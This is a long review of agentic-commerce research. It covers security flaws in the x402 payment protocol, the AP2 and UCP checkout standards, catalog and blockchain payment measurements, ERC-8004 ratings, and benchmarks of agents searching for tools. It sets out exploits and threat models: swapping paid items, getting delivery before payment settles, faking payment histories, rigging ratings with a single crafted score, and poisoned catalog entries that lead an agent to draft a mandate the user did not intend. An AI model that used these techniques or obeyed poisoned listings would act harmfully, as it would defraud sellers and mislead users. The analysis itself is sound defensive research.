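Checking a payment takes milliseconds, but settling it can take a second or more, so a seller who wants to reply quickly may deliver before the money has arrived. To test what can go wrong, Ling and colleagues examined Coinbase's official software kits in four programming languages and sent payments through Coinbase's live facilitator to a merchant they had set up. They also tested a live AI text service that used payment software from the company Thirdweb. They used only their own accounts and kept the real-money tests under a dollar in total.

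The buyer's signature covers the seller and the amount but not the item, and none of the four kits reliably checked that a payment was for the item requested. In all 100 trials, a payment for one item unlocked another at the same price. The seller still receives the right amount, so this weakness matters mainly when the second item has restricted access or limited stock.

Delivering early can cost sellers more. In 3 of 50 rounds on Coinbase's facilitator, the test merchant delivered twice for one payment. In one burst, the AI text service answered all 50 requests but collected payment for only 4. About 98 percent of the delivered text went unpaid, after the merchant had already used the computing power to produce it. The text was worth less than five cents, but a busy service could lose far more.

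An agent might accidentally cause such losses by sending many requests at once. The study cites a developer's report that in one incident, four out of five simultaneous requests received the same proof of payment.

Merchants can also lose money even when every payment settles. Reasoning models produce hidden text, which the merchant pays for. Suppose the same visible answer can cost the merchant from 1 to 9 cents, depending on how much hidden text the model produces. The merchant can lose 8 cents on a request if it charges 1 cent, and some customers pay nine times what their answer cost if it charges 9 cents. A price of 3 cents can be too low or too high by a factor of three, and any other fixed price can be off by more.

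Ling and colleagues prove the general version. Let *P* be the price of a visible answer, which costs between *C*<sub>min</sub> and *C*<sub>max</sub> to produce. The largest overcharge is *P*/*C*<sub>min</sub> and the largest undercharge is *C*<sub>max</sub>/*P*. Their product is *C*<sub>max</sub>/*C*<sub>min</sub>, which doesn't depend on the price. If the hidden text can be Θ times as long as the visible text and costs as much per token, this ratio is at least 1 + Θ. At least one of the errors must then be at least √(1 + Θ), which is 3 in the example, where Θ is 8.

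The proof is sound, but it applies only to merchants who price by visible output. A merchant who knows its bill for the hidden text can pass that cost on. The study estimates that customers could push up costs by between 35 and 3,213 times across ten models. These figures deserve less weight than the payment tests because they rely on published estimates of hidden reasoning instead of direct measurements.

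The proposed repairs fall to different parties. The protocol's maintainers could have buyers sign the whole request along with the payment, so that it is valid for only one item. Facilitators could mark a payment as in use as soon as they check it. Sellers could withhold their output until the payment settles, move the buyer's maximum payment into escrow first, or collect in instalments as they send the text. They could also refuse requests whose payments they won't be able to settle.

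Ling and colleagues built a version of the seller's defences, which delayed each request by about 28 milliseconds, and reported no successful attacks in 500 trials. They infer that attacks would succeed less than 0.6 percent of the time. That limit is probably a little too low, because their appendix shows that 200 of the 500 trials were not attacks but normal or reasoning-heavy queries, 100 of each. With the 300 real attacks, the same calculation gives a limit of about 1 percent. The tests also leave out item swapping, because sellers can't fix that on their own.

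They reported the flaws to Coinbase in November 2025 and to Thirdweb in January 2026. Their June 2026 census of Coinbase's catalog found only 39 listings with "upto" pricing, so the worst losses probably threaten few sellers for now. Nobody can tell from blockchain records how often these flaws are exploited, because the unpaid deliveries don't appear there.

### Checkout standards for ordinary shopping

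A single paid request isn't enough to buy a jacket, because the shop also needs a size, an address and a way to handle returns. Several groups have written standards for this kind of purchase, and PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a winner, since there probably won't be one. The table includes x402 for comparison.

| Protocol and latest version | What the agent can find | What it can buy | When a person agrees |
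|---|---|---|---|
| x402, version 2 | Any service in a catalog such as the Bazaar | Data, computing and other online services | When funding the wallet and setting its limits |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), 17 April 2026 | Products from shops connected to the agent's app | Retail goods | When authorizing payment |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), 25 August 2026 | The functions of a shop whose domain it knows | Retail goods, with food and lodging to follow | Depends on the payment method, which can include AP2 |
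| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), 0.2, April 2026 | Nothing by itself, as it works inside a shopping protocol | Whatever the shop sells | At the final checkout, or earlier by signing limits |
| Personal Agent Protocol, 1.0, November 2026 | The services of a company whose domain it knows | Depends on the company | At sign-in, and before actions for which the company requires approval |

OpenAI and Stripe's ACP was the first of the retail standards to reach real shops, through the Instant Checkout feature in ChatGPT. The shop includes the current cart in every reply, with items and totals, so the app can show the buyer what the order contains. To complete the order, the agent passes the shop a payment token that stands in for the buyer's card details, and the shop charges it through its usual payment company.

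OpenAI discontinued Instant Checkout in March 2026, after only about a dozen Shopify merchants had used it, according to Eco. The standard behind it continues as payment infrastructure, and its April version, which Stripe documents, also lets a shop publish a discovery file on its own domain. *ACP*, part of a guide by the website-auditing company Lumar, reports that a check on 5 October 2026 found no merchant or platform serving such a file.

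The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) has more momentum. A shop publishes a profile at a fixed address on its domain that declares functions such as checkout. According to UCP's *Core Concepts*, the agent's platform and the shop then agree on the functions that both support in exactly the same version. The agent must already know the shop's domain to find the profile, as it must to find an A2A agent card.

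Shopify's storefronts already advertise the August version, but Salesforce's *Configuration and Discovery* lists only the January and April versions for release 26.9 of its shop software. A platform that supports only the August version may therefore be unable to use those shops. In slides from September, Handa (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft, Target and Hilton among UCP's supporters and describes extensions to food ordering and lodging. Being named in the slides is weaker evidence that a company uses UCP than a live profile would be, and UCP's website still lists the detailed specifications for food and lodging as coming soon.

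### AP2 and its mandates

A shop that receives an order from an agent can't easily know whether the customer agreed to it. AP2 addresses this with mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorized an agent to buy or pay. Google created the protocol and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes authentication standards. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* dates the announcement to 28 April 2026. Mastercard contributed a companion framework, Verifiable Intent, at the same time.

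Each purchase has two mandates. The shop receives the checkout mandate, which covers the items. The payment mandate goes to the companies that handle the money, including the credential provider, which holds the user's means of payment. Both contain a digital fingerprint of the shop's signed checkout, so nobody can attach them to a different order.

When the user is present, the agent prepares both mandates, and the user reads and signs them on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by predictable code with no language model involved. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires this because it treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker.

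Version 0.2 also covers purchases made while the user is away. Google gives the example of buying limited tickets the moment they go on sale. Suppose a user wants two tickets to a concert for at most $150:

1. The agent drafts open mandates, which hold limits instead of a finished order. One specifies two tickets to that concert, and the other a budget of $150 and a particular card.
2. The user signs them on the trusted surface. The mandates also contain the agent's public key, so another program can't use them, and should expire as soon as is practical.
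3. The tickets go on sale for $140. The shop signs a checkout, and the agent signs closed mandates for that exact order.
4. The shop checks that the order matches the first set of limits, and the credential provider checks the payment against the second. At $160 the purchase would fail.

An open mandate is a more precise spending limit than a wallet cap because it can restrict the items as well as the amount. The agent could still try to use it twice. AP2 forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt, but the specification also treats the agent as a potential attacker, which might ignore this rule. A credential provider that sees both payments could enforce it, but two shops that don't share records probably couldn't.

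AAIF's *How does agentic commerce work* points out that an agent with a mandate still needs something to pay with, and that Stripe, Visa, American Express and Mastercard have each built a limited credential that the agent can use in place of the real card.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says today's payment systems poorly support verifiable evidence of user intent. Mandates provide evidence only that the user signed a particular text. In AP2, the agent writes that text after working out what the user wants, and the specification lets developers decide how the agent does this.

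Suppose a user asks for concert tickets "somewhere we can see the stage". The agent drafts a mandate that lists the concert, the number of tickets and the budget but leaves out the view, and the user signs it without noticing. The agent then buys two seats behind a pillar for $140. The signatures are valid and the purchase is within the mandate's limits, but it isn't what the user wanted. A poisoned catalog entry could have the same effect. If it misdescribes a product, the agent may copy the false description into the mandate that the user signs.

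Users could write more detailed limits. Developers can add new kinds of limits to AP2, but each kind needs a fixed procedure for checking it. Such a procedure could check a seat's row or a refund policy, but "a good view" is much harder to check. Detailed limits also take longer to read, and people who approve many purchases may stop reading them.

These are good reasons not to treat a mandate as proof of what the user meant, but mandates are still worth using. A user who is present can spot a bad order before signing it. In a dispute, the signed records show what the user approved and what the shop agreed to sell, which is considerably more than a wallet signature under x402 shows.

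Card companies are working on the same problem. EMVCo, the technical body behind chip card standards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let the companies involved in a payment access information about what the consumer had authorized.

### Signing in with limited permissions

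Many purchases also require the user's account. The premise of the Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy", is that companies today either block an agent or let it sign in as the user and do anything the user can. Meta and Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, announced the protocol on 6 October 2026 and released version 1.0 in mid-November.

A company publishes a poppy.json file on its domain to describe how agents can reach the company and what access they can request. A hotel might let any agent search for rooms, show reservations only after the user signs in, and require the user's approval for a booking. Users normally sign in on the company's own page and choose whether the agent may view the account, make changes or both. If the company allows it, the agent can instead sign in with the user's password, which gives the user less direct control.

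Park (2026), in *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개*, relays Sierra's statement that every Shopify shop publishes the file automatically and that Meta's personal agent, Muse, looks for it on every site it visits. But when Park checked three Shopify shops and the financial company Mercury on 17 November, all four were serving version 0.4, which is incompatible with 1.0.

The live uses still involve the customer when money moves. Mercury's customers can have an agent request a transfer, which Mercury sends only after the request passes the account's approval rules. Members of Turkish Airlines' loyalty programme can have an agent look for an upgrade, but they approve it before paying.

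*Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes an extension to the October draft in which the company proposes an important action, the person approves that exact version of it, and the agent then confirms it. Signed approvals, which would let the company verify that the person agreed, and payments tied to an approval were still on the roadmap when version 1.0 came out.

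## Measurements of live catalogs and payments

Catalogs for agents list tens of thousands of services, but a large share of them don't run. x402 has settled well over a hundred million payments, but in the most thorough count so far, about 85 percent went from a wallet to itself or to another wallet in the same linked group. Some demand is real, but based on public records, it could be anywhere from under $200,000 to about $20 million over nine months on x402's main blockchain.

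### How many listings work

*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) reports that the official MCP Registry held 24,135 servers on 22 August 2026, up from 16,548 on 14 July. Afsar drew 400 at random from the 7,258 active servers that users can download from npm and tried to start each one once, without credentials or repairs. Just under half (195) completed the opening exchange that MCP requires. Of the rest, 150 failed the exchange, mostly because the server never started. Another 53 needed credentials, and two packages were unavailable.

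The test tried each server only once, so temporary faults counted as failures and the true share of working servers is probably somewhat higher. Afsar also ran the test on a hand-picked list of 24 well-known servers, and 16 started. Curation probably helps, but with so few servers some of the difference could be luck.

The random draw leaves out remote servers, which made up about half of the registry by August. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) tried to connect to 179 remote addresses from the official registry and Smithery, a commercial one, and 76 accepted a connection within five seconds. Many remote servers also disappear quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed about 640 active servers on the open internet in July, and Afsar cites its finding that 41.6 percent of confirmed servers disappeared within three days. An earlier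 paper, *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), judged only 7,223 of 16,646 servers on the marketplace MCP.so to be valid, and 3,765 of 14,280 on MCP Market.

Trying a dead listing leads to little more than a failed call, but missing safety notes on working servers may matter more. Of the 2,766 tools on the working servers in Afsar's study, 58.8 percent had none of the optional notes that show an agent, for example, whether a tool only reads data or can also destroy it. Publishers annotated either every tool on a server or none.

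A2A agent cards are much rarer. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) checked 36.1 million domains for a card at the fixed address and found 310 valid ones, nearly all of which they judged harmless. By September 2026, the APIs.io directory's page *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* listed 421 providers that serve a card and graded 258 as conformant. It also found that 124 failed a structural check and 36 still used an address from an older version of the protocol.

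The counts of 310 and 421 cover different populations, so the gap between them isn't surprising. Some of the 124 conformance failures may be cards that follow the current version correctly. APIs.io counts the supportedInterfaces field as an error, but Guirao Aguilera and colleagues list it among the eight fields that version 1.0 requires.

### From 25,163 listings to 249 earners

A service in Coinbase's x402 Bazaar can be online and still have no customers. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a census of x402 payments from July, compares a June copy of the Bazaar with the payment record. The copy contained 25,163 listings that accept payment on Base, the blockchain Coinbase launched, where most x402 payments settle.

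Those listings named only 811 different recipients. Two of the recipients had 10,035 and 9,461 listings, together more than three quarters of the catalog, so an agent browsing all of it would mostly see two publishers' templates. The two had earned about $2,234 in total, or roughly 11 cents per listing.

Of the 811 recipients, 624 had a payment recorded in the census. Coinbase says it lists a service only after settling a first payment for it, so the other 187 may have been paid on another blockchain or outside the census period. The median recipient among the 624 had earned $3.96. Only 249 had earned at least $10, and 97 at least $100. These thresholds are arbitrary, but some threshold is needed because a single test purchase is enough to count a seller among the 624.

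The researchers also sent one request, without paying, to each of the 910 hosts behind the listings. Of these hosts, 805 answered, and 474 of those asked for payment, as a working x402 service should. The other 331 may have stopped selling or made their services free. Some may work normally but require a different kind of request from the simple one in the test, so 52 percent is a rough estimate of the share of hosts still selling.

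### Identifying the payers

Anyone can count x402 payments because they settle on public blockchains. The x402 security study by Ling and colleagues cites a dashboard that showed about 130 million transactions by May 2026. The census examines how many of these payments went to someone other than the payer.

Nothing on the blockchain labels a payment as x402, so the researchers counted a USDC transfer on Base only if one of 30 known facilitators had submitted it and it carried the marker that USDC leaves when one party submits a payment signed by another. Either condition alone counts too many transfers. The marker alone gives a total of $772 million, and counting everything sent from the addresses that submit such payments gives $42.3 billion, most of it unrelated to x402.

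With both conditions, the census counted 136,708,672 settlements worth $44,121,384 over 280 days, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. The average payment was about 32 cents. The census also counted 49.5 million settlements worth $9 million on Solana, another blockchain. Solana has no equivalent marker, so the researchers used a looser rule there and kept the totals separate.

A facilitator submits each payment, so the listed sender isn't the buyer. The researchers identified each payer from the signature that authorized the transfer, and counted 491,587 paying wallets and 116,781 recipients on Base.

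One operator can control many wallets, so the researchers linked wallets that had received money from the same source, often in identical amounts, or whose addresses shared a pattern too unlikely to be chance. Because a cryptocurrency exchange also funds many unrelated customers, a shared funder counted as a link only if nearly all the wallets it funded paid into a single hub, and exchanges and similar services never counted.

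The usual signs of fake trading are of little use here. Identical amounts, constant activity and machine-like timing can all come from an honest agent that buys the same $0.001 forecast every hour. The researchers relied mainly on whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's group, and sorted every settlement accordingly:

| Tier | What the records show | Share of settlements | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
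| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or the money circulated in a group that none of it ever left | 21.20% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | Payer and recipient belong to one linked group, but some money leaves the group | 63.78% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside any group linked to the payer | 15.02% | $12.8 million |

Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025 and then stopped within two seconds of one another. An innocent explanation seems unlikely.

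The largest internal group belongs to an operator called lnpay. A funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and the wallets made 31.6 million payments to one hub. The hub took in $415,765 and sent $408,848 of it back to the funder. Because the remaining $6,917 left the group, the researchers classed these payments as internal instead of fictitious.

### Bounds on real demand

Removing only the fictitious payments leaves $20,258,746, or 45.9 percent of the total value. This is the census's upper bound on independent demand. If the internal payments aren't independent demand either, the bound falls to $12.8 million.

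The lower bound is $187,861, or about $670 a day. It includes only unattributed payments to recipients listed in the Bazaar, because the services they sell can be identified. Payments to services outside the catalog may also be real purchases, but the researchers couldn't distinguish them from ordinary transfers.

The upper bound is 108 times the lower bound, and even the lower bound isn't completely certain, because a seller who funded a test wallet through an exchange would look like an independent customer. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that finding no link between two wallets doesn't prove they are unrelated.

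The blockchain also doesn't show whether a seller delivered anything or why anyone paid. Lnpay advertises a payment gateway, so its internal payments could be bookkeeping for real customers. The researchers allow for this but argue that the payments still shouldn't count as adoption, just as entries in a payment company's own ledger don't count as sales. That seems right for counting payments, but it is less helpful for estimating the number of customers, because real ones might be hidden behind the operator's wallets.

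The main conclusion holds up well if some of the links are wrong. Fictitious and internal payments make up 85 percent of settlements. That share falls to 72 percent if every group that rests on shared funding alone is excluded, or to 62 percent if lnpay is instead excluded entirely from the original figure.

A much weaker estimate comes from a statistical model that the researchers trained on human judgments of 438 wallets. The model classified 88 percent of the payers in the unattributed tier as behaving like fake ones. But real agents are automated too, and people judging a wallet by its activity may mistake automation for fraud. The researchers warn of this bias and exclude the estimate from their bounds.

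Between October 2025 and January 2026, the number of paying wallets fell from 175,234 to 14,581 a month, while payments per wallet rose from 23 to 832. Growing demand would normally bring in more customers. The largest lasting drop in daily payments began on 1 January, the day the dominant facilitator, Coinbase, started charging for each settlement. Some of the large groups also wound down that month, so the fee may not be the only cause.

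Other estimates differ widely. In *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, Levine compared three figures for one 30-day period: $24 million reported, $3 million on the blockchain, and $1.6 million after removing payments that looked circular. He is an investment partner at a16z crypto, so a larger number would serve his interests.

*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 11.64 million settlements on Base over 30 days, in data collected on 3 August, and concludes that x402 has an active payment market. That is about 388,000 payments a day, compared with an average of 145,500 from January to June, but the payments totalled only $639,049. The study also found five sellers for every buyer, whereas in the census payers outnumbered recipients by about four to one. It didn't group linked wallets as the census did, so the rise in daily payments could have come from new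 customers or from another operator's campaign.

### The price of a payment history

Every blockchain transaction incurs a fee, called gas, for the computing it uses. From a sample of receipts, the census estimates that an x402 settlement on Base costs about 0.000000846 ether, the currency in which users pay gas there. For all 136.7 million settlements this comes to about 116 ether, or $355,583 at prices during the period. The cost per settlement is then:

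$355,583 ÷ 136,708,672 ≈ $0.0026, or 0.26 cents

The researchers put the total between $96,000 and $554,000, or 0.07 to 0.41 cents each. Their second estimate, from a larger sample spread across facilitators and months, is $142,996, or about 0.10 cents each. The second estimate is probably more accurate, because the main one is based on 39 receipts from a single day in June, and gas was cheaper in the busiest months.

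The facilitators, not the operators, paid this gas. An operator mainly needed working capital and got most of it back. The money never left the three wallets that paid themselves. Lnpay's group lost $6,917 over 31.6 million payments, about 0.02 cents each. Coinbase's fee has made the practice more expensive since January, but it may not stop someone who wants only a few thousand payments.

This suggests that sellers could inexpensively inflate their standing in catalogs that rank services by payment activity, as the Bazaar partly does, although the census didn't test any catalog's ranking. If a seller created 337 wallets, as many as lnpay's group had, and paid itself ten times from each, the 3,370 payments would cost about $9 in gas at the higher estimate, and the seller would get the money it paid itself back. The median paid recipient in the Bazaar had earned less than $4 in its lifetime,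 so this fake history would probably look better than that of most honest sellers.

This might not put the service at the top of an agent's results, because the Bazaar also ranks by relevance and Coinbase may already discount linked wallets. There is also little sign that the operators in the census were trying to attract agents. Six recipients in the catalog had taken in more than $100,000, and none of them had more than 58 listings. The researchers point to other motives, such as ranking higher on x402scan, a public index that ranks services by completed transactions, and promoting crypto tokens by citing payment volume.

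A catalog could catch crude cases of inflated buyer counts by grouping wallets the way the census did and counting each group as one buyer. This would also undercount the customers of honest sellers if those customers all use the same wallet company, because the company may fund all their wallets from one account.

### Registered agents and their ratings

Some developers hope that agents will check each other's ratings instead of relying on payment histories. ERC-8004, a standard that launched on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026, has one public registry for agents' identities and another for ratings of them. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except its owner or an authorized operator can rate it. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May:

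| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as linked to others | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no rating after removal of flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
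| Median cost of submitting one rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Roughly 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents had a valid file that declared a service. The number of working agents is probably lower, because a declaration doesn't show that anything responds at the service's address. The study's abstract describes these services as live, but its analysis counts agents whose files only declare one.

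Some of the empty registrations are identities reserved for later use, which is a reasonable practice. A platform called Nookplot, for example, registered nearly 7,000 identities on Base and transferred almost all of them to different addresses. However, the registry has no standard way to distinguish a reserved identity from a working agent.

Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 identities on 26 blockchains in August, of which 20,922 advertised an MCP server. Their count for Base is about 10,000 lower than the May count, so the two studies must count identities differently, and comparing their figures does not show steady growth.

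The ratings have worse problems than the registrations. ERC-8004 lets reviewers enter almost any number and doesn't set a scale, so a 4 may be a good score out of 5 or a terrible one out of 100. Some reviewers on Base used the field to record revenue in dollars. The registry can return a plain average of these numbers even when their scales or units differ.

A single reviewer can therefore change an agent's average rating to any value. If an agent has *n* ratings with average *m*, a new rating of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm* changes the average to *t*. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would lower that average to zero.

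Limiting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 would stop this trick but not a slower version of it. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 would need four ratings of 100 to reach an average of 90. Most agents have few ratings, and a single rating of 100 would be enough to raise the median agent's average to 90. One such rating costs about a quarter of a cent on Base, while the median agent whose payments the researchers could trace had received 70 cents.

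Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets trace back to the same original funder. Their main description of this rule excludes smart contracts as funders but, unlike the x402 census, doesn't mention excluding exchanges. Unrelated customers of one exchange could look like a single group, so the shares of linked reviewers may be too high. Regardless of this rule, the ratings lack evidence. Only 6.2 percent of reviewers on Base had sent any USDC during the study period in the way x402 payments require, so most can't have used a standard x402 payment in USDC to buy anything from the agents they rated.

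ERC-8004 itself warns against relying on an unfiltered average of reviewers' scores and leaves other services to decide which reviewers to trust. Xiong and colleagues found that such services don't yet exist in any general form. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, an analysis posted on Ethereum's research forum, reached a similar conclusion and described many of the registered agents as "zombies". For now, an agent choosing a service would do better to ignore these scores than to average them.

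### What developers install

Registries and payment records provide little information about what agents can do once they have a tool. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, looked at 177,436 tools from MCP servers published between November 2024 and February 2026.

Stein searched GitHub for projects that mention "mcp server" and have at least one star, and added servers from Smithery and two public lists. This produced 73,338 candidates. After removing duplicates and unstarred projects, Stein had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check whether each remaining project was a server, and kept the 19,388 servers that clearly described their tools.

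The same model then sorted the tools into three kinds. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people with graduate training in machine learning each labelled 100 tools and agreed with the model 81 percent of the time.

Action tools rose from 27 to 65 percent of use over the 16 months. Disagreement over one label in five probably can't explain a shift this large unless the model's errors also changed over time. The increase came mainly from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Financial tools also grew, with the number of servers able to make payments rising from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

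Stein measured use by downloads, which could be matched to only 3,854 of the servers. One download counts as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has 20 action tools and five perception tools, each download adds 20 to the action total and five to the perception total, even if the agent only reads data. The figures also leave out remote servers and may mostly reflect developers trying things out. They are reasonable evidence that developers increasingly install tools that can act, but not that 65 percent of what agents do is action.

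Stein's figures suggest that many developers have installed browser tools, which lends some support to the argument that catalogs add little to what an agent with a browser can already acquire. The support is limited because a download doesn't show whether the agent had a payment card or permission to sign up for services.

### Who made the choice

None of these studies shows how often an agent chose a service for itself. Publishers decide what to list, and downloads usually come from developers or automated builds. Payments are closer to what an agent does, but they look the same on the blockchain whether an agent or a developer chose the service.

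Ling and colleagues measured how much each wallet's payment rate varied over the day, where 0 means a constant rate. The median was 0.79 for wallets that paid advertised services, 0.12 for the internal groups and 0.08 for the fictitious payers. Payments to advertised services therefore seem to follow people's waking hours. This pattern would fit people giving tasks to agents during the day and people running ordinary scripts equally well.

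Search logs would be much better evidence. If a wallet first paid a service a few seconds after the service appeared in its owner's catalog search, software probably made the choice. Coinbase runs the Bazaar's search and the largest facilitator, so it is well placed to look for this pattern. But searching the Bazaar doesn't require an account, so even Coinbase might struggle to match many searches to wallets.

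## Controlled tests of agents searching and buying

Agents search collections of a few hundred tools fairly well, but they miss more as the collection grows. The order and number of sellers' offers affect what they buy. Models differ widely in how well they handle payments. In a November 2026 test of 12 models, five made no payment errors in 80 tasks, while another five failed more than half of the tasks built around dishonest sellers.

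### Measuring a search

Researchers often score a tool search by recall at *k*, the share of the needed tools that appear in the first *k* results. *Cartograph* (Agyemang, Agyare and colleagues, 2026) tested a search of 374 tools on 49 requests, each with one right answer. The right tool came first for 22 requests (recall at 1 of 0.449), in the first three for 37 (0.755) and in the first five for 40 (0.816).

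For 18 requests, the right tool was among the first five results but not first, so an agent that always took the first result would have missed it. The researchers wrote the requests themselves for tools they knew, which probably made the search easier.

Recall can look good even when the agent can't finish the task. If a task needs three tools and the search finds two, recall is 0.67. A stricter measure, completeness at *k*, counts a task as a success only if the first *k* results include every tool it needs.

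### Searching larger collections

*Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ToolRet, the largest of these tests, which merges more than 30 existing datasets into 7,615 tasks and 43,215 tools. The best search system tested put every needed tool in the first ten results for only 34 percent of tasks, averaged over three kinds of tool. Requests shared far fewer words with tool descriptions than queries did with documents in most of the ordinary search benchmarks compared, so the systems had to work out what a request implied.

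ToolRet and *Cartograph* both use the small embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Its recall at 5 was 82 percent in *Cartograph*, but its recall at 10 in ToolRet was between 16 and 29 percent, depending on the kind of tool. ToolRet's collection is about 115 times larger, its tasks often need several tools, and other people wrote its requests. The comparison can't separate these causes, but it is good reason not to expect a result from a few hundred tools to carry over to an open catalog.

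ToolRet probably understates how often a search finds a usable tool. Its merged datasets contain many similar tools, but it counts only the one named in the original dataset as correct. For example, a search that returns a different news tool from the one named gets no credit, even if that tool would work.

When queries included a sentence about the kind of tool to look for, the best completeness score rose from 34 to 49 percent. GPT-4o was shown the right tools when it wrote these sentences, so they give away part of the answer. An agent that thinks about the task before searching might get some of the same benefit.

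Gan and Sun (2025), in *RAG-MCP*, tested the effect of size more directly by varying the number of MCP servers from 1 to 11,100, with only one suited to the task. The success rate was above 90 percent with fewer than 30 candidates, results were mixed from 31 to 70, and most attempts failed beyond about 100. The test is weaker than its range suggests because it used 20 web-search tasks and one model from early 2025. The unsuitable servers also came from a list of just over 4,400, so the largest tests must have repeated some.

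Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, used newer models and added up to 1,958 real but irrelevant tools to a simulated workplace with 42 tools. In exploratory runs on ten tasks, an agent with all 2,000 definitions loaded failed, while an agent that searched for tools and wrote short programs to call them succeeded 90 percent of the time. Rai also tried having a separate model pick the tools in advance from a list of candidates, but the list's recall fell from 0.65 to 0.44 as the collection grew. An agent that runs its own searches can try again with different words, which may be why it did better.

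Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that tool search raised accuracy from 49 to 74 percent for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5 to 88.1 percent for Opus 4.5. The newer model gained fewer points because it started with fewer errors, but search removed over 40 percent of the errors for both models. Anthropic says only that the tool collections were large. Arcade, which sells a competing product, tested the same feature on about 4,000 tools and measured a retrieval accuracy of roughly 60 percent. Both companies have a commercial interest in the results, and the difference could easily come from the choice of tools and requests.

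A search can also fail because the right tool doesn't exist. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes 49 test queries on one company's live catalog of 2,000 tools. The catalog had no suitable tool for four of them, including a request to extract text from a web page, so the researchers left these out of the score. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring search, but an agent still has to recognize when none of the results are suitable. Another query was for Slack, and the researchers counted the search as a success when it returned a tool for Microsoft Teams, the company's actual messaging platform. In an open catalog, this kind of substitution could connect a user to a service they didn't want.

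### Search errors and choice errors

An agent can fail because its search misses the right tool, or because it finds the right tool but doesn't choose it or uses it badly. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined both kinds of failure on 95 everyday tasks, with 70 MCP servers and 527 tools. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 79 percent of the tasks, and most of the other 11 models completed 30 to 50 percent.

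People then classified the failures of two Claude models. Nearly half were search errors, in which the agent wrote a sensible query but the search didn't return the right tool. In one example, the agent was trying to convert a YouTube video to MP3, and the search didn't return a downloader whose description mentioned extracting audio tracks. Other failures began with the agent's query. For example, an agent asked to summarize the news and save it as a PDF might search for a single tool that does both, when the collection has one tool for each.

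Claude Sonnet 4 completed 64 percent of tasks when each search returned only the top result and 79 percent when it returned five tools, so the agent evidently chose fairly well among the five. Returning ten tools was no better than returning five, which Mo and colleagues think is because the search had few other usable tools to return.

A language model graded the tasks and agreed with human graders about 80 percent of the time, so small differences between models mean little. Afsar cites a study by Bhat and colleagues in which scores from repeated runs of one tool-use test spanned 18.9 points. *LiveMCPBench* also leaves out registration and payment, a large part of acquiring a service, because the researchers made the tests repeatable by removing every server that required a key.

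Choosing from a long list of tools used to be a serious problem for agents. *HumanMCP* (2026) gave three small, older models lists of 10, 50 and 100 tools, and their hit rates were about ten points lower with 100 tools than with 10. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, fell from 98.4 to 88.2 percent. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that irrelevant tools still hurt the performance of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 when there were more than 300 candidates, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 largely coped.

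*ComplexMCP* also shows when searching can be worse than reading the whole list. Its 47 tasks use more than 300 tools across simulated apps, and many tools work only after the agent has used others. The table gives the share of tasks that two models completed:

| How the model got its tools | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full list in its context | 55.3% | 41.8% |
| One search at the start, 30 tools | 13.5% | 11.3% |
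| One search at the start, 60 tools | 27.7% | 24.8% |
| Its own searches during the task | 36.9% | 25.5% |

In one of the simulated apps, sending a message can require the agent to turn on network acceleration, look up the recipient's ID and lift a block on the contact. A search for "send a message" may return only the tool for the final step. Searching during the task helps because the agent can look for a missing step after an error, but it must first work out what is missing.

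Anthropic found that search improved accuracy, but Li and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy. Both results are plausible. The full tool list in *ComplexMCP* takes only about 30,000 tokens, which current models handle easily, and its tasks depend on tools that the request doesn't mention. Li and colleagues also used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which had the lowest average completeness of the search systems in ToolRet's test without added instructions. A better search system would probably narrow the gap. With hundreds of thousands of tools, an agent has to search anyway.

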